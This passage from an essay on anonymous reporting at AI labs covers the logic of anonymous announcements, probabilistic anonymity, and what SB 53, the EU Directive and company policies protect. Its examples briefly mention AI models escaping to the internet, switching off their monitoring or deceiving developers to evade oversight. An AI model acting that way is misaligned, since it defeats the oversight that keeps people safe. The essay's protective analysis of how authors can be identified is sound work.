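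Whether the assumption behind φ‡ holds in a real workplace depends partly on what staff have heard about reporting. The NSW Ombudsman's *Dealing with anonymous and de-identified voluntary PIDs* (2026) covers public officials' reports of wrongdoing, or "public interest disclosures", in the Australian state of New South Wales. It recommends that agencies' policies include information to help officials consider, before they report anonymously, how likely an investigation or speculation is to reveal their identity anyway. This is sensible advice for each official, but colleagues can read the same policy. When a report arrives, they have some reason to think that its author weighed the risk and found it acceptable. That moves the workplace closer to the middle row of the table than to the first, because weighing a risk once is much weaker than knowing that ▲φ is true.

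### The Russian Cards problem

Ågotnes and colleagues compare their result with a card puzzle from the 2000 Moscow Mathematics Olympiad, which van Ditmarsch analysed in *The Russian cards problem* (2003). Anne and Bill each draw three cards from a set of seven, numbered 0 to 6, and Cath gets the last one. Anne and Bill must tell each other their hands by speaking openly and truthfully in front of Cath, without her learning who holds any card but her own. In the puzzle, everyone knows who is speaking and the cards are secret, whereas readers of an anonymous report can see its content but not who wrote it.

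Suppose Anne holds cards 0, 1 and 2, Bill holds 3, 4 and 5, and Cath holds 6. If Anne says "I have 0 or 1," the words alone don't tell Cath which of those cards Anne has, because Cath has neither. But van Ditmarsch (2004), in *The case of the hidden hand*, points out that Cath also knows Anne wants to keep her cards secret. If Anne held only one of the two, then for all she knew Cath might hold the other, and would learn from the statement which one Anne had. Anne would not have taken that chance, so Cath can conclude that Anne holds both.

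Anne makes much the same mistake as the author who counts to three. Both check that their words don't identify them, but forget that the audience can also ask who would have dared to say those words.

Anne does have a safe option, which is to say that her hand is one of 012, 034, 056, 135 and 246. Bill holds 3, 4 and 5, and each of the last four hands contains at least one of his cards, so he knows that she has 012. Cath holds 6 and can rule out the two hands that contain it. Of the other six cards, none appears in all three remaining hands or is missing from all three. Bill then announces that Cath has 6, which tells Anne his hand, but Cath still can't tell whether Anne or Bill holds any of the other cards.

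If Anne leaves 246 off her list, the statement fails, again because of what Cath can infer from Anne's motives. Cath reasons that if Anne did not have 0, Anne would have had to consider that Cath might have it. Cath could then have crossed out every hand on the list except 135, and Anne would not have risked that. So Anne has 0. A similar argument shows that she has 1, and Cath then knows Anne's whole hand because only one hand on the list contains both cards.

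Anne can also give too much away by making her list longer. Suppose she adds 245 to the original five hands, and everyone knows that she expects Bill to work out her hand from this one statement. If she held 245 or 246, she could not expect this, because Bill might hold 0, 1 and 3 and be unable to tell which of the two she had. Cath can therefore cross out both, which leaves the same four hands as before, and she learns everything. A vaguer anonymous report, by contrast, is never less safe than a detailed one. Anne has two known aims, to inform Bill and to keep Cath ignorant, and Cath can draw conclusions from either. Under φ‡, an author's only aim is to stay anonymous.

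### Why it is not enough to say afterwards that nobody knows

*Keeping secrets with public communication* (van Ditmarsch, 2002) shows that a safe statement in the card puzzle is equivalent to two announcements in a row. Anne says something she knows to be true, and then everyone hears that it is common knowledge that the third player has not learned any of the cards.

Reports cannot be treated in the same way. Ågotnes and colleagues show that φ‡ is not equivalent to someone posting φ unsigned, with no assumption about motives, and a trustworthy outsider then telling everyone it is common knowledge that only the author knows who wrote it. The case with the phone call is a counterexample. In v the evaluator can make an intentionally anonymous announcement of p. If she makes an ordinary unsigned one instead, the analyst cannot rule out y, where the evaluator and the manager are the only two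 who know and either would recognise the other's post. So although the author is hidden, this is not common knowledge, and the outsider cannot truthfully say that it is.

The outsider could make a weaker statement, that only the author knows who wrote the post, and repeat it if necessary. Ågotnes and colleagues test this on the three-person case, where an ordinary unsigned post of p leaves five pairs, three with s and two with t.

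The first statement removes (t,a), where the manager knows from the log that the evaluator wrote the post. The second removes (t,b), for a reason explained below. Further repetition changes nothing. The three pairs with s remain, and in each the author is hidden from both colleagues. But if it had been common knowledge from the start that authors post only when it is safe, there would have been no post in s. The outsider's statement concerns whether anybody has in fact identified the author. The known wish to stay anonymous affects the earlier decision to write, and the evaluator won't post if she can't rule out t, even when t is not the real situation.

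The statement can also do harm. Suppose the situation is t and the manager wrote the post. Neither of the others can name him, as we found earlier, so the outsider truthfully says that only the author knows who wrote the post.

The engineer can now work out who wrote the post. If the evaluator had written it, the manager would have known from the log, and the outsider's statement would have been false. So the manager wrote it. The statement was true when the outsider made it but became false once the engineer worked this out, which is why a second statement removes (t,b). Logicians call a true statement that becomes false because it was announced an unsuccessful update, and van Ditmarsch found several among the statements that fail to solve the card puzzle. At a lab, an executive who truthfully assures staff that nobody has worked out who wrote a report could give one of them the last piece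 of information needed to identify the author.

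## What if readers guess, compare notes or hold false beliefs?

The logic of unsigned statements treats an author as hidden until a reader is certain who wrote the report. It also assumes that readers don't compare notes, all see the report at once, never believe anything false and follow every argument to its conclusion. Real readers break all of these assumptions, sometimes to the author's benefit.

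### Suspicion short of certainty

An employer who strongly suspects someone can take them off a project or let their contract lapse. Suppose ten engineers know that a lab's content filter failed in testing, and one of them, Farah, argued openly for delaying the release. An anonymous report about the filter arrives. Their manager thinks Farah is 20 times as likely to have written it as each of the other nine. If we give Farah a weight of 20 and each of the others a weight of 1, the weights add up to 29, so the probability that Farah wrote the report is 20/29, or about 69 per cent. For each of the others it is 1/29, or about 3 per cent.

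The logic treats all ten alike, but Halpern and O'Neill's definitions, some of which use probabilities, do not. The table applies these definitions to Farah, assuming she wrote the report. Two of the definitions, probable innocence and beyond suspicion, come from Reiter and Rubin's 1998 work on Crowds, a system for anonymous web browsing.

| Definition | What it requires | Does Farah have it? |
|---|---|---|
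| Minimal anonymity | The manager is not certain that she wrote the report | Yes |
| k-anonymity | He thinks any of at least k people could have written it | Yes, for k up to 10 |
| Total anonymity | He thinks anyone but himself could have written it | Yes, if he and the ten engineers are the whole group |
| α-anonymity | His probability that she wrote it is below a chosen limit, α | Only if α is above 69 per cent |
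| Probable innocence | He thinks she is no more likely to have written it than not | No |
| Beyond suspicion | He thinks she is no more likely to have written it than any other possible author | No |
| Strong probabilistic anonymity | He thinks all the possible authors are equally likely | No |
| Conditional anonymity | The report tells him nothing about who wrote it, except that somebody did | Yes, if the text contains no clues |

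Farah's anonymity would improve only slowly as the number of possible authors grew. With n colleagues of weight 1, the probability that she is the author is 20/(20 + n). It takes 21 colleagues to bring this below 50 per cent and 181 to bring it below 10 per cent.

Even a low probability of being the reporter may not be enough to protect someone. In one of Halpern and O'Neill's examples, Alice thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Bob performed a particular act, and a 0.09 per cent chance for each of 1,000 other people. Bob probably didn't do it, but he is about 111 times as likely to have done it as anyone else. An employer who could question only one person would choose him.

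Conditional anonymity requires less than the other probabilistic definitions, and Halpern and O'Neill think it is often all that someone can reasonably expect. They received three unsigned reviews after submitting an early version of their paper to a conference. Any member of the programme committee could have written any of the reviews, but Halpern and O'Neill made fairly good guesses from the content and from what they knew of the members' specialities. They had a fair idea of who would review the paper even before the reviews arrived, so no procedure could have made all the members seem equally likely to them. The reviewers could only hope that the reviews would add nothing to what Halpern and O'Neill already suspected.

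The report should therefore leave Farah's probability at 69 per cent. If it contains an argument she is twice as likely as her colleagues to make, her weight rises to 40 and her probability to 40/49, or about 82 per cent. She can remove that argument from the report, but she can't take back what she said at work. Conditional anonymity therefore measures how much the report reveals about its author, not how safe she is. If everyone had been sure in advance that Farah would report, she would have conditional anonymity without even minimal anonymity.

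If readers guess rather than wait until they are certain, an outspoken author is worse off, but a quiet one can be better off. Suppose Hugo, who never objected to anything, wrote the report. The manager thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that Hugo wrote it and mostly suspects Farah. If the manager's estimates are sound and he punishes Farah, there is a 31 per cent chance that he has punished the wrong person.

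### Colleagues who compare notes

Ben thinks that either Ada or Chloe wrote the report about the missing test result, and Chloe thinks that either Ada or Ben did. If Ben and Chloe truthfully tell each other that they didn't write it, both will know that Ada did.

Suppose that m possible authors, none of whom wrote the report, compare notes in this way. Together they rule out m people. The author stays hidden from them only if at least one other person remains, so there must be at least m + 2 possible authors. For one reader thinking alone, m = 1, which gives the usual three. For Ben and Chloe, m = 2, so Ada would have needed four.

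If readers reason with probabilities, comparing notes has an effect before they reach certainty. Suppose Farah wrote the report about the filter, and m of her nine colleagues compare notes and rule themselves out. They then put the probability that she wrote it at 20/(29 − m), which is 80 per cent for four colleagues and 95 per cent for eight. They are certain only when all nine compare notes, as the rule predicts.

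A manager who asks everyone whether they wrote the report is less dangerous to Ada, its author, than Ben and Chloe are. If Ada is willing to lie, the manager hears ten denials and can't rule anyone out. Ben and Chloe can rule each other out because they believe each other.

The rule gives only a minimum, because colleagues can also compare what they knew about the incident. In the case of the model that reached the internet, the evaluator could not name the manager as the author in t because she thought the engineer might have read the file. If the engineer mentions not having opened it, the evaluator knows that the manager wrote the post, even though nobody has discussed who wrote it.

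Distributed knowledge is logicians' term for what a group could work out by combining its members' information. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact is true in every situation that no member can rule out. Ågotnes and colleagues propose strengthening their definition of safety with some variant of distributed knowledge, so that a report would count as safe only if the other members of the group could not find the author by sharing what they know. They leave this for further work.

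A formal analysis of readers who compare notes would have to choose a variant of distributed knowledge, because what people jointly know can differ from what they can tell one another. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (2025) constructs an infinite model in which three people's combined information settles a question, but two of them have nothing informative to say, so talking leaves all three as unsure as before. This gap is unlikely to protect anyone at a lab, where colleagues can easily tell each other things like "I never opened the file."

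### A report that few people read

A hotline report initially reaches only a few people, which helps the author. A compliance officer who could not have written the report has nobody to rule out, so two possible authors are enough to keep the officer from being certain who wrote it (the m + 2 rule with m = 0).

The change makes reporting possible in the three-person case. The evaluator and the manager know about the incident in both s and t, and the engineer knows about it only in s. Nobody could safely post on the message board in either situation. Now suppose one of them writes to the hotline instead, only the officer reads the message, and we replace "three" with "two" in the definition of safety. The first pass keeps both s and t, because at least two people know about the incident in each. The second pass keeps a situation if at least two people know that the situation is s or t. The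 evaluator and the manager always know this, so the second pass removes neither situation. The evaluator or the manager can therefore safely write to the hotline, even if the officer has seen the access log.

They are safe only until the officer passes the report on. Suppose the situation is t, the evaluator wrote the report, and the officer asks one other person about it. If that person is the manager, he knows immediately who wrote it, because he can see from the log that nobody else could have. If it is the engineer, the engineer learns of the incident but can't tell which of the other two reported it.

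Two possible authors also have little protection from suspicion. If the officer considers them equally likely, each has a 50 per cent chance of having written the report, and an employer who heard this could act against both.

### Readers who are wrong

In the epistemic models, a reader who is certain of the author's identity is always right, but real readers can be certain and wrong because people repeat rumours and misremember meetings.

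Hearsay usually makes an author harder to find. Suppose five people opened an incident file and each told two friends about it. If the friends are all different people, there are now 15 possible authors. A manager who looks only at the file's access log will still suspect the original five, and will miss the author if one of the friends wrote the report.

But rumours change as they spread, and a mistake can narrow down who wrote a report more than a correct detail does, because fewer people share it. Ada told the meeting about 6 runs out of 50. If Chloe heard "16" and repeated it to one friend, a report that mentions 16 runs would point to Chloe or that friend.

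A report can also mislead readers about its author's position. If it begins "I was not at the meeting, but I have heard that", Dev will look for somebody who wasn't there. If Ada wrote it, this false opening protects her but draws suspicion onto the people she might have told. It also gives an investigator who discovers that it is false a reason to doubt the rest of the report. An author can also mislead readers unintentionally, for example when an evaluator writes "the evaluation team" where readers would expect "my team".

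Readers' own mistakes can lead them to the wrong person. Suppose Ben wrote the report. Dev wrongly remembers that Ben left the meeting before Ada showed her result, and he is convinced that Ada would have signed her name. He concludes that Chloe wrote it. Dev does not suspect Ben at all, but Chloe may lose her job over a report she did not write. Ben may not stay anonymous either. If Chloe can prove that she didn't write the report, Dev will go back over what he remembers, and Ben may feel obliged to come forward before then.

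Ben has α-anonymity whatever the limit, because Dev gives him a probability of zero. The definition doesn't protect Chloe, because the limit applies only to the person who wrote the report. We could apply it to everybody, which would be a version of Halpern and O'Neill's "unsuspectibility". But if the reader is sure that one of k people wrote the report, the k probabilities add up to 100 per cent, so at least one must be 1/k or more. With three possible authors, somebody always has a probability of at least 33 per cent. If Dev suspected all three equally, Chloe would be better protected than she is under his false certainty, but Ben would be less protected.

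Ågotnes and colleagues would like to extend their theory to logics of belief, in which readers can be wrong about who made an announcement. A report could then be anonymous because no reader correctly identifies its author, even if every reader is sure that someone else wrote it.

### Almost common knowledge

Authors have to guess too, but the strict definition of safety, written ▲φ, requires an author to know that a report is safe, so a single remote possibility of danger can keep everyone silent. Ågotnes and colleagues suggest relaxing the definition as the game theorists Monderer and Samet relaxed common knowledge in 1989.

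Monderer and Samet replaced knowledge with belief above a threshold, say 90 per cent, which leaves room for a little doubt. Something is then a common belief if everyone thinks it at least 90 per cent likely, everyone thinks it at least 90 per cent likely that everyone thinks this, and so on without end.

Ågotnes and colleagues do not work out the corresponding definition of safety, but there is a natural one. A report is safe at 90 per cent if at least three people each think it at least 90 per cent likely that the report is both true and safe at 90 per cent. This definition is circular, like the earlier one, and we can handle it the same way, by starting with all the situations and removing those that fail.

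In the three-person case, suppose the evaluator is 95 per cent sure that the engineer has read the file. Suppose also that an engineer who has not read it thinks an incident unlikely. In s, all three people know about the incident. In t, only two do and the engineer doubts it, so the first pass removes t, along with u. The second pass keeps s if three people think it at least 90 per cent likely that the situation is s. The manager and the engineer are certain of it and the evaluator is 95 per cent sure, so s remains and any of the three can post, whereas none of them could under the strict definition.

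The evaluator takes a 5 per cent risk by posting. She cannot tell s from t, so she will also post in t, where both of her colleagues can identify her. The manager sees from the log that nobody else could have written the post. The engineer, who learns about the incident from the post, reasons that the manager would have seen the danger and kept quiet. If the evaluator were only 80 per cent sure that the engineer had read the file, she would not post in s or t, and nobody else would post either.

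The relaxed definition also helps the forty employees who each opened an incident file alone and all stayed silent under the strict definition. Suppose that anyone who opens the file is at least 90 per cent sure that at least two others have opened it. Then whenever three or more people have opened it, at least three people are at least 90 per cent sure that three or more have. Those people are also at least 90 per cent sure that at least three people hold this belief, and so on at every level, so all forty can report.

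Serious doubt at every step does not stop this chain of reasoning. In the canteen experiment by Bolander and colleagues, two people arrive on buses ten minutes apart. If each thinks the other is equally likely to have come on the earlier or the later bus, each gives the safer possibility a probability of only 50 per cent. That is below a threshold of 90 per cent, so the argument against going to the canteen still holds at every step, as before.

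### How many steps real readers take

Even a reader with all the necessary information may not see what follows from it. In the "dirty faces" game, players make more mistakes when the reasoning takes more steps. Lin re-analyses an experiment by Bayer and Chan with groups of two and three players. When a player saw only clean faces, and so didn't need to think about anyone else's reasoning, 94 per cent of choices were correct in groups of two and 92 per cent in groups of three. When a player saw one dirty face and had to draw a conclusion from another player's silence, the figures fell to 62 and 58 per cent. When a player saw two dirty faces, which required a further step, only 36 per cent of the decisive choices were correct.

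People do poorly in these games partly because they doubt their partners' reasoning. Cedegao, Ham and Holliday (2021) removed this doubt in *Does Amy Know Ben Knows You Know Your Cards?* Each participant played with two computer players, Amy and Ben, and was told that the computers never made mistakes. The game uses four aces and four eights. Each player gets two cards and sees everyone's cards but their own, and the players take turns saying whether they know what they hold.

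Suppose you see that Amy has two aces and Ben has two eights. Amy says she doesn't know her cards. If you had two eights, she would see all four eights and know she had aces, so you don't have two eights. Then Ben says he doesn't know his cards. If you had two aces, he would see all four aces and know he had eights, so you must have one of each. Readers need the same reasoning to identify an author, because each statement rules out situations in which the speaker would have known more.

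Cedegao and colleagues analysed data from 211 participants, who won an average of 4.16 games out of ten. Participants did significantly worse in games that required more than one level of reasoning about what others know. When Cedegao and colleagues fitted a model with limited reasoning depth to each participant, the most common depth was one level.

Top, Jonker and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Theory of Mind Models Based on Public Announcement Logic*, re-analysed the same data and found somewhat deeper reasoning. They count a step only when a person switches to somebody else's point of view. More than 35 per cent of participants fit best at two steps, the most common depth. Another 14 per cent fit best at five steps, but they may not have reasoned that deeply, because a player can win many of the hardest games by saying "I don't know" every time.

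Other kinds of experiment give similar results. In a "beauty contest" game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Someone who expects the others to average 50 will choose 33. Someone who expects the others to choose 33 will choose 22, and repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, ran the game with 72 students and asked each to write a message persuading a teammate to adopt their choice. The suggested numbers averaged 36.56, almost the same as the 36.73 in a classic experiment from 1995. The messages of 11 students showed no strategic reasoning.

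Readers' limited depth of reasoning protects an author from many of them individually, but poorly from a whole workplace. A reader needs two steps of reasoning to expose someone who only counted to three before posting. If each of five well-informed colleagues independently had a 36 per cent chance of taking both steps, there would be about an 89 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. Colleagues may also do better than experimental subjects. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, find that cognitive ability and experience both predict deeper reasoning. Someone whose job is to find the author also has days to think and can write down the possibilities.

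Readers who think further can also make worse mistakes, because they have to guess how carefully the author thought. Wang and colleagues found that, in a variant of another number-choosing game, the students who reasoned strategically had mistaken beliefs about what the unstrategic ones would choose. Suppose the situation at a lab is s and the evaluator posts on impulse, without considering who else knows. The engineer assumes that the author checked that three people knew about the incident. The evaluator couldn't have known that, so the engineer rules her out and blames the manager.

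## What do laws and company policies promise staff who report anonymously?

Someone whose colleagues could identify them as the author of an anonymous report may still be safe if the law forbids colleagues to try, or forbids the employer to act on what they find. The rules that apply to AI labs deal much more with how the employer acts than with attempts to identify the author.

The two most important laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and the European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019. SB 53 applies to companies that train the largest models, and most of those companies have their headquarters in California. The directive sets minimum standards that each member state writes into its own law. The European Commission's AI Office and OpenAI have also made commitments.

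| Channel | Who may use it | Must it take anonymous reports? | What the author hears back | Protection of the author's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal channel under SB 53 | Covered employees of large frontier developers | Yes | Monthly updates | Anonymity, with no further rules |
| California's Attorney General | Covered employees; other employees if a law was broken | No | Nothing set by SB 53 | Only in the Attorney General's published summaries |
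| Internal channel under the EU Directive | Workers at companies with 50 or more | Each country decides | Receipt within 7 days, feedback within 3 months | Handlers must keep the name, and clues to it, confidential |
| AI Office's whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to an AI provider | Yes | Receipt within 7 days, results within 3 to 6 months | The AI Office has chosen to follow the Directive's standard |
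| OpenAI's Integrity Line | All personnel, including contractors | Yes | Notice when a safety review ends | OpenAI has no access to identifying metadata |

None of these rules expressly forbids an employer from trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points this out for California and adds that companies will probably be able to identify people who report through their internal channels.

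### California's channel for covered employees

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from punishing covered employees for certain reports about safety. Only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also run an anonymous reporting channel. An employee may use it if they believe in good faith that the company has broken the Act or that its activities present a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and if it arises in one of a few ways, such as a model evading its developer's control.

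These conditions affect what an author has to write, and so how easily readers can identify them. Suppose Ada's lab is a large frontier developer. Her result, that the model switched off its monitoring, may not meet the conditions by itself. SB 53 counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring as a critical safety incident, but not if this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. Her better argument is that the lab broke the law by leaving the result out of its risk report, because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and in good faith. But fewer colleagues may have noticed the omission than any other part of her report, so the fact most likely to bring her within the law is also the most likely to identify her.

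Nor can she easily hide behind vaguer wording, because the law asks for a specific danger.

### How the definition of a covered employee shrinks the list

The California Legislature defined a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Nobody yet knows how many people this includes, and a court may have to decide. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading could cover a large share of a lab's staff, including anyone who works on information security. A narrow reading might cover only the safety team, or only those team members who deal with catastrophic risks.

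A narrower reading of who is covered leaves fewer possible authors, at least if the company lets only covered employees use the channel. In the earlier example, ten engineers knew that a content filter had failed in testing. Any of them could have written a report about it if the channel is open to all employees. If it is open only to covered employees and two of the ten are covered, only those two could have written the report, and the one who didn't would know that the other did.

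The restriction makes little difference to Dev's list, because Ada, Ben and Chloe are all evaluators and are probably all covered. It makes more difference to the compliance officer's list of forty names. If twelve of those employees are covered, the officer can narrow the list to twelve before reading Ada's report.

Readers can use the restriction to narrow down who wrote a report only if they know who is covered. Ben may not know whether the engineer at the next desk is covered, and if he doesn't, he can't rule the engineer out. But the company has to decide who is eligible, and its list of eligible users can narrow down who wrote the report, as the access log did in the case of the model that reached the internet.

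SB 53's notice rule could lead a company to create a list of covered employees without meaning to. A developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by keeping a notice on display at work or by writing to each of them once a year and having them acknowledge it. A company that writes only to the employees it considers covered ends up with a record of their names. Displaying a notice creates no such record, and it also lets employees see that their colleagues have been told about the channel.

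Companies could fix this by opening the channel to all staff. The law allows it, but they may choose not to. The Institute for Law & AI argues that other employees who used the channel to report a violation of the law would most likely have legal protection, because California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already covers reports to anyone at the company with authority to investigate the violation.

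Amendments to the bill removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Frontier developers often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so some of the people who know most about an incident may have no right to report it through the anonymous channel. Excluding contractors also makes the covered employees who worked alongside them easier to identify, because anyone trying to work out who wrote a report can rule the contractors out.

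### Who reads a report in California

A large frontier developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The Institute for Law & AI counts this among the law's strengths, because the board can see what worries the staff and how the company has responded. But it also means that more people read each report, and some of them may have heard the author's original complaint and might recognize who wrote it.

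There is an exception for an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report. It would keep a report about the chief executive's conduct from the chief executive, provided the accusation was clear enough for somebody to notice. The exception doesn't help Ada, because Dev is a manager, not an officer or director, and nothing in SB 53 prevents the company from showing him the report.

The law also doesn't specify who should receive reports, asking only for a "reasonable" process. The Institute for Law & AI worries that a company could give the channel to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. It also criticises the law for not requiring a confidentiality policy. Because the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, the channel has to let it reply to anonymous staff.

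Covered employees may instead report to the state's Attorney General or to a federal authority. The California Legislature exempted their reports from the Public Records Act, so a journalist or a rival cannot obtain one by request. But SB 53 doesn't require the Attorney General to take anonymous reports or to keep an author's name confidential. The Attorney General may also pass reports on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the list doesn't include risk to the author.

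The Attorney General's annual reports, the first of which is due in 2027, will contain anonymised and aggregated information about what covered employees have reported. They must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. Aggregation gives less protection when there are few reports. If only three arrive in a year and one concerns a model's weights, staff at the company that had trouble with its weights could work out who sent it, even without a name.

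### The rest of American law

Outside SB 53, American law's protection of AI staff from retaliation varies by state and industry. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, though many cover particular industries, such as railways and food. California's general statute protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, but not one who warns of a danger that breaks no law. Illinois protects employees who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. New York's general statute also covers such dangers and extends to contractors. An evaluator whom SB 53 does not cover may therefore be protected in Chicago, but not in San Francisco, for reporting a serious danger that breaks no law.

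These state laws limit what an employer may do to someone who reports, and do not give anyone an anonymous channel.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of the gaps for staff outside California. Congress had not passed it as of January 2026, according to the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI).

When a report contains trade secrets, its legal protection depends partly on who receives it. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This does not cover disclosure to a newspaper, and it does not obviously cover a California employee's disclosure to an office in Brussels.

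### Europe protects clues as well as names

The Directive lets each member state decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports and follow them up. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the Directive for AI staff, note that some authorities do not allow anonymous reports. But if an employer identifies and punishes someone who reported anonymously, the Directive itself gives that person the same protection as someone who signed their report. To qualify, the person must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that it concerned a breach of EU law that the Directive covers.

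The Directive's confidentiality rule comes closer than anything in SB 53 to addressing the problem that the logicians study. Without the author's explicit consent, nobody may disclose the author's identity, or any other information from which someone could deduce it "directly or indirectly", beyond the staff authorised to handle the report. A compliance officer who showed Ada's two paragraphs to Ben would therefore seem to break the rule if Ben could tell from them that she was the author, even if her name wasn't on the page. Disclosure is allowed where the law requires it for an official investigation or court proceedings, but the author must normally be told first. Member states must have penalties for people who breach the duty.

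What someone can deduce from a report depends on what that person already knows, and the officer may not know what that is. In situation t of the internet case, the evaluator posts and the manager can identify her because he has the log. An officer who had never heard of the log would see nothing in the message that pointed to her, and might show it to the manager without realising that he could identify her. If the evaluator had reported confidentially, the officer would at least know whom to protect and could ask which colleagues might recognise her. With an anonymous report, the officer has to protect the author's identity without knowing it. Asking the author through a secure inbox helps, but in this case she doesn't know what is in the log either.

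The rule also applies only to disclosure. If Ben reads about the test in a newspaper and remembers who presented it, he has worked out Ada's identity without anyone disclosing it.

### The AI Office's tool

The AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three staff members receive all reports sent through the office's whistleblower tool, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI says the AI Office adopted the Directive's confidentiality standards voluntarily and was the first EU-level body to do so. AIWI gave some advice on drafting the channel's policies, so its account is not fully independent, and it says it cannot verify the protections in practice.

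Staff who want to report anonymously have to find the right form. The European Commission also runs a general *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires complainants to identify themselves and give contact details.

For its first eight months, the channel offered confidentiality but no protection from retaliation for reports that concerned only breaches of the AI Act. Koivula and Koch give 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Directive explicitly covers such breaches. Some AI-related reports already qualified for protection before then under older laws on product safety, consumer protection or data protection. The Directive treats a report to an EU body the same as one to a national authority, so an employee who went to the AI Office after that date would not lose protection by bypassing national authorities.

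The Directive has two limits that matter for AI labs. Koivula and Koch think it unclear whether it covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model, which is when insiders are most needed. A report must also concern a breach of some rule. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that companies now have more time to comply with the requirements for high-risk systems. Until those requirements apply, an employee can hardly report a breach of them.

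Staff in California may also use the tool, but they lack EU protection from retaliation, which depends on having a work relationship governed by EU law. They still get the AI Office's promise of confidentiality, its expertise and its power to act against the company. That might be enough for someone whose employer would never find out. AIWI advises American insiders to talk to a lawyer first, partly because some may qualify for separate protection through the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

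### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI lets all its personnel, including contractors, use the Integrity Line. This is a wider group than SB 53 requires, so each anonymous report could have come from more people. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) praises the company for this and suggests that others do the same.

OpenAI also tells staff that it has "no way to access the metadata" that would identify an anonymous author. This promise is useful, but it covers only the hotline's technology. The compliance team, or the experts it consults, might still work out who the author is from the report itself. OpenAI promises to respect requests for anonymity, which could mean that it won't try to identify the author, but it doesn't say so explicitly. If Compliance asks for a meeting, the author can refuse.

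OpenAI's policy makes its most explicit commitment about identifying details in an appendix for the European Union, which adopts the Directive's wording and promises not to disclose, without consent, a report author's identity or information from which someone could deduce it. Elsewhere the policy says only that a limited number of people will see the information on a "need-to-know basis". If two members of one team, one under a European contract and the other in San Francisco, sent in the same report, only the European would have a written promise covering identifying details. The American would have to trust that a subject-matter expert consulted on the report would not be shown the paragraph that identifies its author.

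AIWI assessed OpenAI's three-page 2024 policy and made 13 recommendations. It found that the 13-page policy of January 2026 at least partly addressed 8 of them, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. On confidentiality, AIWI still objects that the consent rule appears only in the European appendix and that the policy doesn't explain more fully how the company protects identities. It also found no commitment to several things SB 53 requires, including monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, and a separate route for accusations against senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of these in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report can rely only on the policy.

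AIWI praises OpenAI for its time limits, but the policy sets out the two-day acknowledgement and the update within 30 days for misconduct reports. For an anonymous "AI Safety Concern", it promises instead that Compliance will follow up and say when the review has ended. OpenAI adds that this review is not a formal investigation. Ada could report the missing test result either as misconduct, because it was an intentional breach of safety policy, or as a safety concern, and her choice might affect how she is treated.

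OpenAI's policy lets staff report to regulators, law enforcement and Congress without notifying the company, but it lists media leaks as misconduct, alongside theft and fraud. OpenAI also asks staff to report misconduct they notice. The policy protects Ada if she uses the hotline, but if she takes the same two paragraphs to a reporter and Ben guesses that she did, OpenAI asks him to tell the company. Only the policy's European appendix mentions that the law may protect disclosures to the media, in limited circumstances such as an imminent danger to the public. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even in such circumstances.

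### What the other labs have published

Anthropic has released a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety measures for increasingly capable models. In January 2026, AIWI described this policy as less comprehensive than OpenAI's and said that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published nothing comparable. In June, *AI Companies*, AIWI's tracker of whistleblowing policies, listed all five companies and the French developer Mistral as disclosing that they have a policy, but only OpenAI as making its policy and system public. Anthropic did not qualify, presumably because its published policy covers only breaches of one document. None of the six published information on how its system had performed, such as the number of reports or what happened to the people who made them.

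This makes the companies' promises on anonymity hard to compare. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, says in its AI Safety Index that unpublished policies make a neutral assessment extremely difficult, according to AIWI's summary.

Secrecy about the policy can also directly affect anonymity, because staff who want to know the rules have to ask someone. One insider told AIWI that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. According to at least one former insider, managers would automatically hear if an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. Suppose Dev, a manager, learns in March that Chloe has taken the course, and an anonymous report arrives in April. Even if the report contains no clue to its author, Dev may suspect Chloe, whether or not she wrote it. If the policy were on a public website, she could have read it at home.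 Making the training compulsory for everyone would work equally well, because taking it would no longer set Chloe apart from her colleagues.

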